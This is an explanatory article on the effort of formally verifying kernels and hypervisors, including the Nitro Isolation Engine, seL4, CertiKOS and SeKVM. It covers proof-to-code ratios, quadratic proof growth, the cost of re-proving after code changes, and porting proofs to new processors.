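The engine's developers kept to a restricted form of Rust they call μRust, which leaves out features that are hard to reason about, such as traits and dynamic dispatch. They defined the meaning of μRust in Isabelle/HOL and gave each function a contract. Proving a contract shows that if its conditions hold beforehand, the function always finishes and the specified result holds afterwards. The proof also rules out memory errors and crashes.

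Even simple cases need long specifications. For example, a virtual processor can request that the engine switch on another virtual processor. If it names itself in the request, it must already be on, so the engine should return an error and change nothing else. The formal specification of this case is complicated because it has to account for several other checks the engine has already carried out by that point.

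The team proved integrity and confidentiality separately from functional correctness. Integrity here means that operations on one virtual machine leave another's private state unchanged. The confidentiality proof compares pairs of possible runs, as seL4's does. The engine wipes a virtual machine's memory before reusing it.

Graviton5 has 192 cores, so concurrency matters. In the December 2025 announcement *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan explained that AWS had verified the engine's locks and barriers separately with Verus and Iris, a logic for concurrent programs. In *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus*, Parno (2026) also describes key components of the engine as verified with Verus. Amazon Science has left to future posts how the team reasons about concurrent code, so this part is hard to compare with CertiKOS or SeKVM.

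#### What the proof does not yet cover

Mulligan's announcement describes the engine as behaving as specified "for all operations", but later accounts are more precise. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, in the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, list what the proof covers:

- the core calls for managing virtual machines
- power management for virtual machines
- various utility calls
- some of the handling of aborts, which occur when a memory access or instruction fails

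The proof does not yet cover the management of PCI devices, such as network and storage cards, or the virtual interrupt controller, which delivers device signals to virtual machines. The device gap is important because a device that can write directly to memory may bypass the page tables. Hyperkernel's one serious isolation bug involved a table for a device.

Saidi similarly writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proof at launch covers the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. The proof assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. AWS plans to extend it to all the major security-relevant parts of the engine and to let third parties inspect the code and proofs.

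#### The size of the proof and its missing price

Mulligan put the models and proofs at about 260,000 lines in December 2025. *Nitro Isolation Engine*, by Chong and Dockins, gives the same figure for the engine already in production. By June 2026 the models and proofs had reached 330,000 lines, more than a quarter larger than six months earlier. AWS has not explained how much of the increase covers new operations.

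According to Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL*, much of this total consists of descriptions of the processor, the Rust code and the required properties, rather than proof in the narrow sense. When the proof had about a quarter of a million lines, a standard laptop could check it in half an hour. AWS compares the proof's size with seL4's, which is fair for the 2009 seL4 proof but not for the current one, which is much longer.

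AWS's announcements, blog posts and talk abstracts give neither the person-years nor the engine's size in lines of code. There is also a white paper, described in AWS's conference slides (AWS, 2026) as a technical account of the architecture and by Amazon Science as covering scope and assumptions.

The length of the proof is a poor guide to the missing figure. Its 330,000 lines would take 33 person-years at the rate of seL4's original proof, including the work on seL4's tools, and 20 at SeKVM's rate. They would take only about 7 at the rate of CertiKOS's concurrency work, if all 95,000 lines that Gu and colleagues count belong to that work.

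### The projects side by side

Blank cells mean that there is no figure to quote. Serval does not appear because it is a tool.

| System | Code | Properties proved | Several cores? | Tool | Person-years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 lines of C | Functional correctness | No | Isabelle/HOL | 20 | Klein and colleagues |
| CertiKOS (mC2) | 6,500 lines of C and assembly | Functional correctness; system calls always return | Yes | Rocq | 4 | Gu and colleagues |
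| SeKVM (KCore) | 3,800 lines | Confidentiality and integrity of virtual machines | Yes | Rocq | 2 | *A secure and formally verified Linux KVM hypervisor* |
| Ironclad | | Correct, secure applications on a memory-safe kernel | | Dafny | 3 | Its developers |
| Hyperkernel | 50 entry points | Functional correctness; isolation | No | Z3 | | Nelson and colleagues |
| Atmosphere (prototype) | | Functional correctness; memory separation | One at a time in the kernel | Verus | | Its developers |
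| VeriSMo | | Security of a module inside a virtual machine | Yes | Verus | | Its developers |
| Verisoft XT (Hyper-V) | About 100,000 lines of C | Parts of the code only | Yes | VCC | | Its participants |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | | Functional correctness, confidentiality and integrity for the operations covered | Locks and barriers verified separately | Isabelle/HOL, Verus, Iris | | Chong and colleagues |

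The rows are not directly comparable. seL4's 20 person-years include 9 for tools and libraries, while CertiKOS started with a verified compiler and Ironclad with an existing kernel. SeKVM's figure covers proving that a very large system is secure, but not that it is correct. The code sizes are also counted differently. Trustworthy Systems counts only 7,500 of seL4's 8,700 lines of C as verified in the original proof, because the other 1,200 are start-up code. The xv6 proof by Kaashoek and Zeldovich has no row because AI agents wrote it, and its 102 days do not convert into person-years.

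The table also overrepresents successful projects, because teams that abandon a proof rarely publish how much effort they spent. Verisoft XT is visible mainly because its members published papers about their methods during the project. Some successful proofs took 2 to 4 person-years, but a team starting a new one should expect a higher average once failures are included.

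## What does a proof-to-code ratio tell you?

Papers about verified systems often compare projects by their proof-to-code ratio, the lines of proof divided by the lines of verified code. A typical list gives 20:1 for seL4, 15:1 for CertiKOS, 7:1 for SeKVM and 5:1 for Ironclad. Although seL4's proof is the oldest of the four, this list is not enough to conclude that proving a line of code now takes a third or a quarter of the effort it once did.

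Gernot Heiser, a co-author of the main seL4 papers, took this list from a peer-reviewed paper he does not name. In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on the blog microkerneldude, he calls the ratio "a meaningless metric". He has a stake in this because seL4 ranks worst on the list, but his main argument is not about seL4.

### The same code with a longer proof

Heiser's example is a function that takes a list of integers A and returns a sorted list R. Its full specification, stated informally, has five conditions.

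```
1.  R is a list of integers
2.  R is as long as A
3.  no number in R is smaller than the one before it
4.  every number in R occurs in A
5.  every number occurs exactly as often in R as in A
```

A function that ignores the numbers in A and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to the right length, satisfies the first three conditions but fails condition 4. A function that turns [1, 0, 1] into [0, 0, 1] fails only condition 5, because it has lost a 1 and gained a 0.

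Suppose two teams verify the same code, one proving conditions 1 to 3 and the other proving all five. The second team needs a longer proof, so it reports a higher ratio, which looks worse even though the team has proved more. The ratio also depends on the choice of algorithm. Many sorting algorithms satisfy all five conditions, but some take far more code than others, and a longer program lowers the ratio unless its proof grows in proportion.

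seL4's ratio also rose. In 2009 it was about 19:1, with 165,000 lines of proof. The kernel still has about 10,000 lines of code, but its proofs had passed a million lines by 2022, which makes the ratio about 100:1. It grew because the team extended the proofs to security properties, more processors and some components outside the kernel, not because the proof became less efficient.

The projects on the usual list also proved different things. CertiKOS runs on several cores, for example, while Kaashoek and Zeldovich note that Ironclad verified whole applications on a single-threaded system.

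### Counting the specification as well

Heiser argues that the size of the specification matters more than the size of the code. He obtained the missing counts from the paper's authors, updated some others and published them all, in thousands of lines:

| System | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof ÷ code | Proof ÷ specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 34 |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 68 |
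| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 14 |
| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 9.5 |
| Unnamed Rust system A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 10 | 8.3 |
| Unnamed Rust system B | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2.3 | 4.6 |

seL4 has the longest specification, nearly three times as long as SeKVM's. The table also shows how much the ratio depends on counting. The original paper gave system B a ratio of 7.5:1, and the updated counts make it 2.3:1. SeKVM's ratio would rise from 6.4 to 8.6 with the 32,700 lines of specifications and proofs that other accounts of the project list.

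Dividing by the specification instead of the code doesn't make the comparison fair. A ratio compares projects fairly only if the two quantities grow in proportion, so that a project twice the size has twice as much proof. The best evidence, from seL4's own developers, suggests that proofs grow much faster.

### Proofs that grow with the square

Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software*, looked for something a team could measure early in a project to predict the size of the proof. They analysed 15,018 lemmas (statements with proofs of their own) and about 215,000 lines of Isabelle proof. Four of the six proofs came from seL4: the invariants, the first refinement, integrity and confidentiality. They did not include the second refinement, which reaches the C code. The other two, from a public library of Isabelle proofs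 called the Archive of Formal Proofs, concern a Java-like programming language and SAT solvers, which search for solutions to logical formulas.

Matichuk (2018) explains in *Automation for Proof Engineering* how the team measured each lemma. The size of a statement is the number of different definitions it relies on, directly or indirectly. In the page example, the lemma "give preserves the ownership rule" mentions give and the rule, which rely on owner and map, so all four count, as does anything they rely on. The size of a proof is its own length plus the length of every lemma it uses from the same project. A three-line proof that relies on an eleven-line lemma therefore has a size of 14.

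Some lemmas mention large definitions that their proofs don't use. The statement "C or not C" is true whatever C means, but if C relies on 300 definitions, the statement's size is over 300. The team therefore made a second, adjusted count that leaves out any definition whose content the proof never uses. This count requires a finished proof, so it can help explain proof sizes but cannot predict them.

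In all six cases, proof size grew roughly with the square of the adjusted statement size. The table gives R² for the quadratic fits, which is the share of the variation in proof size that the curve accounts for. A perfect fit would have an R² of 1.

| Proof | Lemmas | R², raw count | R², adjusted count | Coefficient of the square (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 invariants | 2,790 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.043 |
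| seL4 first refinement | 4,143 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.017 |
| seL4 integrity | 724 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.006 |
| seL4 confidentiality | 1,665 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.008 |
| Java-like language | 5,215 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| SAT solvers | 481 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 4.1 |

Straight lines and exponential curves fitted poorly, and a cubic curve fitted barely better than a quadratic one. The raw count failed for confidentiality because a group of lemmas mentioned seL4's entire abstract specification even though they stated something quite general.

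For the seL4 invariants, the fitted curve for a statement of size s is:

```
lines of proof  =  0.04325 × s²  −  4.399 × s  +  100.4
```

The main theorem about the invariants has an adjusted size of 949. The curve gives about 34,900 lines of proof for it, and the actual proof has 32,214. For a statement twice as large, the curve gives about 147,600 lines, more than four times as many.

The square probably arises because every operation must preserve every invariant. A kernel with twice as many features needs roughly twice as many operations and invariants, so it needs roughly four times as many checks. seL4's developers had already guessed during the project that their effort was growing this way.

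A curve fitted to one proof does not predict the length of another, even when both concern the same kernel and come from the same group. The curve fitted to the invariants predicts about 46,000 lines for the main integrity theorem, which has an adjusted size of 1,083, but the actual proof has 8,116 lines. The good fits may also be weaker than they look, because lemmas that build on the same earlier lemmas share many of the lines counted.

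Blanchette, Haslbeck, Matichuk and colleagues repeated the analysis for the whole archive, which held 215 entries in April 2015, in *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*. The quadratic curve fitted well, with an R² above 0.7, for only 50 entries, mostly proofs about software. About half the entries fitted poorly or had too few lemmas to test. Even among the best fits, the coefficient of the squared term ranged from 0.07 to 21.29, a factor of about 300. Blanchette and colleagues concluded that this measure of statement size is too coarse to predict proof size by itself.

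### Applying the square to whole systems

Heiser extends the result from single lemmas to whole systems and uses lines of specification instead of numbers of definitions. If he is right, the fairer measure is proof size divided by the square of specification size, both in thousands of lines. By his counts, this is about 6.9 for seL4, 8.3 for SeKVM, 48 for CertiKOS and 2.7 for Ironclad. For the two Rust systems, it is about 14 and 2.1.

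By this measure, seL4 needed slightly less proof than SeKVM for its size, despite its higher proof-to-code ratio. Growth in proof length with the square of specification length would also explain the difference in ratios. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* reports that the length of seL4's code grows in proportion to the length of its specification, so the proof-to-code ratio would grow in proportion to the size of the system. A bigger system would have a higher ratio even if its developers worked just as efficiently. seL4's specification is 2.9 times as long as SeKVM's, and its proof-to-code ratio is 3.0 times as high.

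That is a close match, but it is based on only two systems, and CertiKOS doesn't fit. CertiKOS has a shorter specification than SeKVM but a ratio more than twice as high. One reason may be what the table counts as specification. The 1,400 lines for CertiKOS seem to be the 450 lines that specify its system calls plus 943 that describe the hardware. The 95,000 lines of proof seem to include 5,249 lines that the CertiKOS team calls specifications. Because the calculation squares the length of the specification, it magnifies the effect of these choices. Moving the 5,249 lines to the specification reduces the result from 48 to about 2, while counting only the 450 lines for system calls raises it to about 470.

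The comparison between tools is just as uncertain. seL4, CertiKOS and SeKVM used proof assistants, while Ironclad and the two Rust systems used SMT solvers. Heiser's charts suggest that solvers might reduce the amount of proof by a factor of five, though he doesn't present his curves as predictions. System A needed far more proof for its size than the other two solver-based systems, perhaps because it is very small and some overhead doesn't shrink with the system. Matichuk and colleagues studied only Isabelle proofs, so their data don't show whether the quadratic relationship applies to solvers.

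The argument also has a gap, because the 2015 study counted definitions and Heiser counts lines. Matichuk expects the two to grow together but did not measure this, and Klein and colleagues list it as future work.

### Splitting a system into modules

If the square does hold, dividing a system into parts should make the proof cheaper. Let V be the cost of verifying a system whose specification has size S, with V proportional to S². Heiser splits the system into k equal and independent modules, each with a specification of size S/k:

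```
one module:      (S/k)²  =  S²/k²,   so it costs V/k²
all k modules:   k × V/k²  =  V/k
```

Five such modules would need 33,000 lines of proof in total where a single system like seL4 needs 165,000.

Heiser calls this argument "vastly over-simplified". Modules are rarely equal, and their interfaces need specifications of their own. If those make the total specification c times as long, the proof effort becomes c² × V/k. With five modules and a total specification that is 50 percent longer, the proof takes 45 percent of the original effort instead of 20 percent. At about 2.2 times the original length, the saving is gone. The team also has to prove that the modules together do what the whole system should.

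Heiser does not expect the method to help with seL4. He jokingly defines a microkernel as what remains "when you pull all the easy bits out of the kernel", and in what remains almost everything depends on everything else. Releasing memory, for instance, is safe only because of facts about every capability and every object, so an invariant covering those facts can't belong to one module.

CertiKOS, which is built in layers, is the obvious counterexample. Heiser replies that every supposedly similar but more modular system he has seen was less general or slower, but he doesn't name these systems, so the claim is hard to check. Atmosphere partly fits his description, because its developers left out capabilities.

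The argument is more promising outside the kernel. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* describes LionsOS, an operating system for embedded devices that consists of small components running on seL4. Its Ethernet driver only translates between a particular network card and a standard interface, and a separate component shares the card among programs. seL4 prevents one component from overwriting another's memory, so a proof about the driver doesn't have to rule that out. Each switch between components takes roughly 400 to 600 processor cycles, but LionsOS still outperformed Linux on workloads with many switches. Its developers have left verification for later, so the predicted saving can't yet be checked against actual proof sizes.

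### From lines of proof to person-years

A smaller proof saves work only if lines of proof reflect effort, as they do within the seL4 group. *Productivity for proof engineering* (Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, 2014) compared size and effort for nine projects connected with seL4 and found a strong linear relationship, with twice as many lines taking about twice as many person-weeks.

The relationship also held for individuals. For 24 individual contributions, Klein and colleagues added up the size of every change a person had made, including work that was later replaced. They report an R² of 0.93 for these contributions and 0.91 for whole projects, but the slopes are quite different. Anyone converting lines of proof into weeks of work therefore has to know whether the count covers only the finished proof or everything written along the way.

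The number of lines written per person-year also differs between groups. It is about 15,000 for seL4's two refinement proofs and about 16,000 for SeKVM's specifications and proofs. Ironclad's 33,000 lines took 3 person-years, or 11,000 per person-year, although that time also included building the applications. The figure for the CertiKOS team's concurrency work is nearly 48,000. A line of proof can therefore take several times as much work in one project as in another.

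The seL4 researchers also tested whether code size could be estimated before a formal specification is written. They used COSMIC function points, an international standard for measuring software by its requirements. seL4 had no requirements document, so they counted the function points of each kernel call from the user manual and isolated the code and specifications for that call. Function points correlated only weakly with the length of the C code (0.19, where 1 is a perfect match), and the correlation could easily have arisen by chance. The size of the abstract specification correlated much more strongly, at 0.92, so an accurate estimate seems to require a formal specification first.

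Together, these studies suggest that doubling the size of a specification roughly quadruples the proof effort. Matichuk estimates that 100,000 lines of code, ten times as much as seL4, could require tens of millions of lines of proof. At 15,000 lines per person-year, even 30 million lines would take 2,000 person-years. Hyper-V, which Verisoft XT tried to verify, had about 100,000 lines of code. But the estimate assumes a system as tightly connected as seL4, and no one has tested this quadratic relationship on a finished proof of a system that large.

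### Where the ratio is still useful

The ratio works well for comparing proof methods when the code and the theorem stay the same. Matichuk developed Eisbach, a language for automating repeated steps in Isabelle proofs, and used it to rewrite parts of seL4's first refinement. The new proofs were much shorter and established the same facts about the same kernel, so the reduction was a real gain in efficiency.

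A team can also use its own ratio to plan the rest of a project. If it has verified a third of a kernel, it can estimate the remaining work from how many lines of proof that third took and how many it writes per week. The estimate will probably be too low if the quadratic relationship holds, because later features have to preserve the invariants of earlier ones. Klein and colleagues recommend starting with figures from a previous project and correcting them as the proof develops.

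*Code to Qed, the Project Manager's Guide to Proof Engineering*, published in 2024, proposes a way to estimate effort without data from a similar project. The method divides the proof into planned steps and tracks progress through them. The paper describes a trial on a small kernel whose verification was still under way, in which a project manager new to proofs found the detailed planning helpful. The trial does not show how accurate the estimates are.

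All these uses assume that people write the proof. The xv6 proof has a much higher ratio than any system in Heiser's table, but AI agents wrote it, so its length is a poor measure of the human work it took.

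## What does it cost to re-prove a kernel after its code changes?

A proof applies to one exact version of a kernel, so any change to the code can break part of the proof. seL4's developers have recorded repairs that took two or three days and others that took well over a person-year. The effort depends more on how many other proofs relied on the behavior of the changed code than on how many lines changed.

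Klein and colleagues say they cannot give a general figure for the effort of re-proving, but they report how much effort individual changes took. The table lists these changes from least to most effort. Blank cells mean there is no separate figure.

| Change | Writing it | Re-proving |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | about 1 day | 2 to 3 days |
| System call that combines existing calls | 1 day | under a week |
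| Scheduler that rotates between isolated groups | | 1.8 person-months |
| Fast path for messages | | 5 person-months |
| Reply capabilities | | about 12 person-months |
| Removing open choices from the specification | | 18.5 person-months |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 18 to 24 person-months |

The 31.2 person-years that the team counted up to 2014 already include these repairs. That total covers the fast path, the scheduler and the work on the specification. The team made the other two large changes before it finished the correctness proof in 2009, so the effort for them is presumably part of the 8 person-years for the first refinement.

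Even large repairs to seL4's proof took much less work than starting again. In 1979 DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis had argued that verification had no future because real programs keep changing, and a modified program might be as hard to verify as the original. Donaldson (2026), who turned from formal methods to testing, quotes this objection and gives seL4's reply capabilities as an example of the problem. The seL4 team put the repairs for reply capabilities at 17 percent of the original proof effort, and those for interrupts and page tables at about 32 percent of the time it had spent on verification until then. These percentages imply a baseline of 5 to 6 person-years, the effort at an early stage of the proof, rather than the 20 person-years the finished proof took.

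### What makes a change expensive

Local optimisations that leave the kernel's visible behaviour unchanged take the least effort to re-prove. The specification stays the same, and only the proof about the changed C code needs repair. Klein and colleagues found that the effort was always low and roughly proportional to the size of the change. Even the fast path, the largest optimisation, mainly affected the second refinement, which links the C code to the executable specification. The proof work for it took 5 person-months, partly because the engineer also had to extend the verification framework.

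A new feature takes fairly little work to prove if it has little to do with the other features. The new system call in the table runs a short, fixed sequence of existing calls as a single step. Each of those calls already preserved every invariant, so there was presumably little left to prove about the sequence.

Re-proving takes more work when a feature brings its own data structures. *seL4* gives the example of a scheduler queue stored as a doubly-linked list, where each element points to both of its neighbours. Any pointer operation in the kernel might damage the list, so the proof must show that every one of them preserves the invariant that the list's pointers agree. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces required many new invariants like this. That change modified about 12 percent of the existing Haskell code and added another 37 percent, but the old invariants needed only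 minor adjustments.

Reply capabilities affected less than 5 percent of the code but took at least half as much re-proving as interrupts and page tables. Relative to the amount of code, that is at least roughly five times as much. This was because they broke invariants that the rest of the proof relied on and also needed new ones. For example, if a reply capability for a thread exists anywhere, that thread must be waiting for a reply. The capability and the thread can be in different parts of memory, so code that wakes the thread for some other reason has to make sure that no such capability remains.

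### A cheap change to the scheduler and an expensive one to its specification

Two changes to the same part of a kernel can require very different amounts of proof work, as seL4's scheduler shows. The original scheduler ran the highest-priority thread that was ready, whichever program it belonged to, and this can leak information. If program B has a higher priority than program A, A runs only when B is idle, so B can send A a secret by choosing when to be idle.

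To prove confidentiality, the team wrote a scheduler that divides programs into groups called domains and gives each domain a fixed turn:

```
before:  run the next ready thread of the highest priority

after:   if this domain's turn is over, move to the next domain in the list
         run the next ready thread of the highest priority in this domain
```

If a domain has nothing to run, the processor idles until the turn ends, so the timing of the other domains' turns leaks no information to them.

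Re-proving the kernel after this change took little effort. The abstract specification let the scheduler pick any ready thread, so proofs about the rest of that specification could not depend on which one it picked. Other operations could still mark threads as ready or blocked in the same way.

But the confidentiality proof also needed a specification that determines which thread runs next, so the specification has to include the scheduler's queues and the order of the threads in them. It then has to define how every operation that wakes, blocks or deletes a thread changes the queues, and the verifier has to repair the proofs about all of these operations. The scheduler was one of several places where the specification had left a choice open. Removing the choices that programs could observe took the team about ten months and about ten times as much work as the new scheduler.

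Hardly any of this work involved the C code. Apart from the new scheduler, the security proofs led to just one minor change to it. An effort estimate based on the number of changed lines of C would have been close to zero.

### Keeping the proof and the code together

The original proof took from 2005 to 2009, and its developers have maintained it ever since. In slides from 2016, Klein cites a colleague's conclusion that verification is fast compared with maintenance, which never ends.

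seL4's kernel developers try out new features in an experimental branch, a separate version of the code without a proof. Adding a feature to the main version creates an obligation to re-prove the kernel, so the developers first discuss it with the proof team. In 2015, the two teams would choose the next feature together and copy it to a small branch of its own. Once the proof team had verified it there, they merged the code and the proof into the main versions. Small updates took between a day and a few weeks, and only a few large features went through each year.

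Gerwin Klein (2015) wrote on the seL4 mailing list that predicting how much work re-proving would take was "a bit of a black art". Many cases were easy to predict, but a change to something central could invalidate a lot of the proof. The team had rarely faced such a change, partly because it tried to choose changes that fit the way seL4 already worked.

Whenever someone commits a change to the code or the proofs, an automatic system rechecks the proofs and identifies the parts that no longer hold. The system also records which version of the proof belongs to which version of the kernel (Klein and Kolanski, 2021, *Proof Robustness in the seL4 verification*).

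Many changes should not affect the proof, because they concern processors or options that the verified configuration does not use. Before compilation, a program called a preprocessor selects the source code that each configuration needs. Developers can compare its output for the verified configuration before and after an edit. If the output is identical, the proof still applies.

In 2012, seL4's proof had about 390,000 lines and took 8 hours to check, according to Bourke, Daum and colleagues in *Challenges and Experiences in Managing Large-Scale Proofs*. Someone who changed an early definition could wait hours to find out whether a much later proof still worked. The team therefore built a cache that records which definitions and theorems each lemma depends on. If none of these has changed, the lemma must still be provable, and Isabelle can skip its proof. Even so, one person in the 2016 slides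 estimated that they had spent weeks waiting for Isabelle over the years.

Good proof design can limit how much of a proof breaks when the code changes. For example, one tool automatically proves that sets of functions preserve an invariant they have nothing to do with. Klein and Kolanski also advise referring to a general collection of rules about sizes instead of the rule for one table, so that the proof is more likely to still work if that table's size changes.

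Projects that use SMT solvers have a different maintenance problem. A solver may prove something quickly and then fail, or run out of time, after someone renames a variable. Donaldson cites reports from AWS of verified Dafny code that stopped verifying after small and seemingly unrelated edits. On one AWS project, an authorisation engine, the problem got worse as the code grew and eventually delayed deployments. Atmosphere and VeriSMo also depend on SMT solvers, so their developers may face the same problem. Even a short proof may still take a lot of work to maintain.

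### Nine years for the mixed-criticality kernel

seL4's largest new feature, support for mixed-criticality systems (MCS), had one of the longest waits for a proof. In these systems, a vital program shares a processor with less important ones and must work correctly whatever they do. The original seL4 was not well suited to this because a high-priority thread could keep the processor for as long as it had work.

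Heiser (2020) illustrates the problem with a network driver and a control loop. The driver needs a high priority because it must respond quickly to frequent interrupts, but if it misbehaves it can leave no time for the control loop. In the MCS kernel, each program has a scheduling context, which grants it a budget of processor time in every period. A driver with a budget of 2 time units in every 3 can use at most 67 percent of the processor. The control loop has a budget of 25,000 units in every 100,000, or 25 percent, which the driver can no longer use up.

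A program can also lend its scheduling context to another. When a client sends a request to a server that has no context of its own, the server uses the client's time budget. If the budget runs out before the server finishes, the kernel raises an exception so that the system can handle the interrupted request.

seL4's mixed-criticality (MCS) kernel is much harder to verify than the new domain scheduler, which only changed how the kernel picks a ready thread. In the MCS kernel, sending a message can also transfer the right to run. The project's page *MCS (mixed-criticality systems) kernel* lists new objects, new relations between objects and changes to how the kernel passes messages. seL4's general rule about references requires a thread and its scheduling context to refer to each other, so code that deletes either one has another link to clean up. Klein and Kolanski name MCS and multicore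 support as changes that abstraction could not hide from the rest of the proof.

Trustworthy Systems (2017) released the MCS code as a separate branch on 14 June 2017, after the proof work had begun. Gernot Heiser (2017) wrote that month that the branch was still being verified and might contain bugs, and that the verified main version remained the one to trust.

The forecasts were far too optimistic. In early 2018, Trustworthy Systems announced in *Paper describing temporal integrity / MCS scheduling support* that it expected to finish the following year, though with "no guarantees yet". In February 2020, Heiser expected the proof to be complete that year. Proofcraft (2026), which June Andronick and Gerwin Klein of the original proof team help to lead, finally announced the result on 29 June 2026. The proof covers functional correctness on RISC-V processors, and Proofcraft is now moving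 it to 64-bit Arm.

That was nine years after the code appeared and about seven years later than the 2018 forecast. The dates don't show how many people worked on the proof or how continuously, so they can't be converted into person-years. Proofcraft says only that the verification took "considerable effort". MCS is therefore missing from the table of costs, although it probably took more effort than any other change so far. As a result, the recorded figures understate how much work re-proving has taken.

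### A change that fitted the existing proof

A later extension to the domain scheduler went much faster. Developers used to compile the list of domains and the length of their turns into the kernel from a C file. Changing the list produced a different kernel, so a supplier could not distribute a verified binary and let customers set their own schedules. The schedule also could not change while the system ran. This was inconvenient for virtual machines, for example, which may need long turns while they start up and short ones afterwards to respond quickly.

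*Runtime Domain Schedules* (Klein, Kolanski and Zupancic, 2025) proposes letting a program set and switch schedules while the system is running. The program needs a capability that seL4 already had for managing domains. If nobody uses this capability, or if it no longer exists, the kernel behaves as before and the existing confidentiality proof still applies. A start-up program can therefore choose a schedule and then delete the capability, which leaves the system with the fixed schedule that the proof requires.

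Proofcraft wrote and verified the new code, which was released in seL4 15.0.0 on 31 March 2026, less than seven months after the proposal. It helped that the change was far smaller than MCS and that its design confined the new behaviour to systems that use the capability, so other systems did not need a new confidentiality argument.

### Features that wait for a proof

Re-proving also affects users, who may have to choose between a feature and a proof. Anyone who needed MCS before June 2026 had to run an unverified kernel. Trustworthy Systems had planned to keep the MCS code in its own branch until the proof was complete and then replace the main version with it, but the developers merged it earlier. The seL4 change log describes the merged code as "not verified", and since version 11.0.0 users have been able to turn it on with a configuration option. Someone running seL4 is therefore not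 necessarily running the verified kernel, and users need to check which options they have selected.

Multicore support has gone without a proof for even longer. An experimental multicore version for x86 existed in 2014, and version 6.0.0 added multicore support for 32-bit Arm, but the seL4 feature table lists the Arm support as unverified. Proofcraft has been working on a proof for a simpler arrangement, in which a separate copy of the kernel runs on each core.

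Which features get proved first depends partly on money. In his 2015 message, Klein said that a request for a verified feature outside the team's plans had to come with enough funding to make the work worthwhile. Some features had also stayed in the experimental branch for a while because they needed more work before anyone could verify them. The burden of keeping the proof current also includes improvements that the team never attempted because they would have disturbed too much of it, but there is no record of these to count.

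Unproved code can have the kinds of bugs that the proof rules out elsewhere. seL4 17.0.0 came after an audit of unverified configurations and the parts of verified configurations that the proofs do not cover. The release fixed a number of problems, including some that affected security. The AI company Anthropic had reported several of them.

### Changes that become simpler

A proof can sometimes reduce the work of changing a kernel. Klein and colleagues mention an optimisation that originally needed a patch of about 20 lines. The verification team knew from the invariants that one line was enough.

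They do not describe the patch, but the page example from the beginning shows how this can happen. Suppose a programmer rewrites the release operation to make it faster and, to be safe, adds a loop that searches for other addresses pointing to the same page. The one-address rule guarantees that there are none, so the programmer can delete the loop. Without a proof, removing such a check would be risky. The patch is one recorded case, though, and small optimisations still usually take two or three days of proof for each day of programming.

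The more important saving is that the verified code needs no fixes for implementation bugs, which are a frequent reason to change ordinary software. In 2015, Klein listed the reasons for changing seL4 as new features, simpler interfaces and better performance. The team has not estimated how much work it avoids, so the saving can't be compared with the effort of re-proving. Developers still have to fix bugs in unverified code, and they may have to change the specification if it describes the wrong behaviour.

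## What does it cost to move a proof to new hardware and keep it working?

seL4's original proof covered a single version of the kernel, for one kind of 32-bit Arm processor on one board. Its developers have since moved the proof to x86-64, RISC-V and 64-bit Arm, and they finished the security proofs for 64-bit Arm only in August 2026. In the meantime Isabelle, compilers and circuit boards kept changing, so the proofs needed work even when the kernel stayed the same.

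The announcements of these ports include dates, and often funders, but not person-years. Dates are a poor measure of effort because the team may have spent months between two announcements on other work or waiting for money.

### Which parts of a proof depend on the processor

Much of a kernel proof concerns things that work the same way on any processor. In the page example, the ownership rule holds on both Arm and Intel chips. In seL4, most of the reasoning about capabilities, threads and messages also applies to any processor.

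How the function map finds a page depends on the processor. Page tables on 32-bit Arm have two levels, so the hardware looks up an address in one table to find a second table, which points to the page. seL4's RISC-V version uses three levels, and x86-64 uses four. Each processor also packs the page number and permission bits into an entry differently. The refinement proof has to connect each format to the simple function map, so the verifier needs a new argument for each one. The kernel also saves different registers when it switches between programs, and operates a different interrupt controller.

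Moving from 32-bit to 64-bit words affects arithmetic throughout the proof, for example wherever it shows that an addition can't overflow or that several fields fit into one word. Sizes written as plain numbers also cause failures. An endpoint, the object through which seL4 programs exchange messages, may take up 2⁴ = 16 bytes, and a proof that contains the number 4 fails on any processor where the size is different. seL4's *Design Spec Refinement Proof* uses named constants in place of many such numbers, so it can refer to the size of an endpoint without depending on its value.

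Some mechanisms exist on only one processor. Processors cache recently used page-table entries and label each with its address space. On 32-bit Arm, seL4 has to look up which hardware label goes with which address space, so the model of the kernel needs an extra function. According to a note in the seL4 proof repository, the models for x86-64, RISC-V and 64-bit Arm also contained this function and proofs about it, although nothing there used them. A developer eventually removed them.

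The C code is similarly divided. According to *Which code is verified*, a discussion on the seL4 forum, the proof for 32-bit Arm covers the shared files that implement kernel objects but nothing in the directory for 32-bit Intel processors.

### Sharing the common part

The seL4 developers began to separate the shared parts of their proofs from the processor-specific parts while proving the invariants for a version of 32-bit Arm with hypervisor features. According to seL4's *Architecture Split*, a guide for people working on the proofs, they rejected copying an existing proof for each new processor and repairing whatever failed, because so much of each copy would be the same.

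A shared proof often needs some fact about the processor. Instead of taking it from the Arm definitions, the shared part states the fact as an assumption, and the part for each processor has to prove it. For the release operation in the page example, this might look as follows:

```
shared part:   assume that clearing a table entry leaves all other entries unchanged
               prove that release preserves the ownership rule
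32-bit Arm:    prove the assumption for a two-level table
RISC-V:        prove the assumption for a three-level table
```

A port to another processor then needs a new proof of the assumption, but the proof about release stays the same. The developers also keep processor-specific definitions in a separate namespace, because Isabelle might otherwise expand one in the middle of a shared proof and make that proof depend on Arm without anybody noticing.

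The division also saves work after the port. Suppose a change to the kernel requires eight days of repairs to the shared part of the proof and two days to the part for each processor. With four processors, separate proofs could take up to 40 days to repair, while a proof with a shared part would take 16. The real saving would be smaller, because repairing the same proof a second time is quicker.

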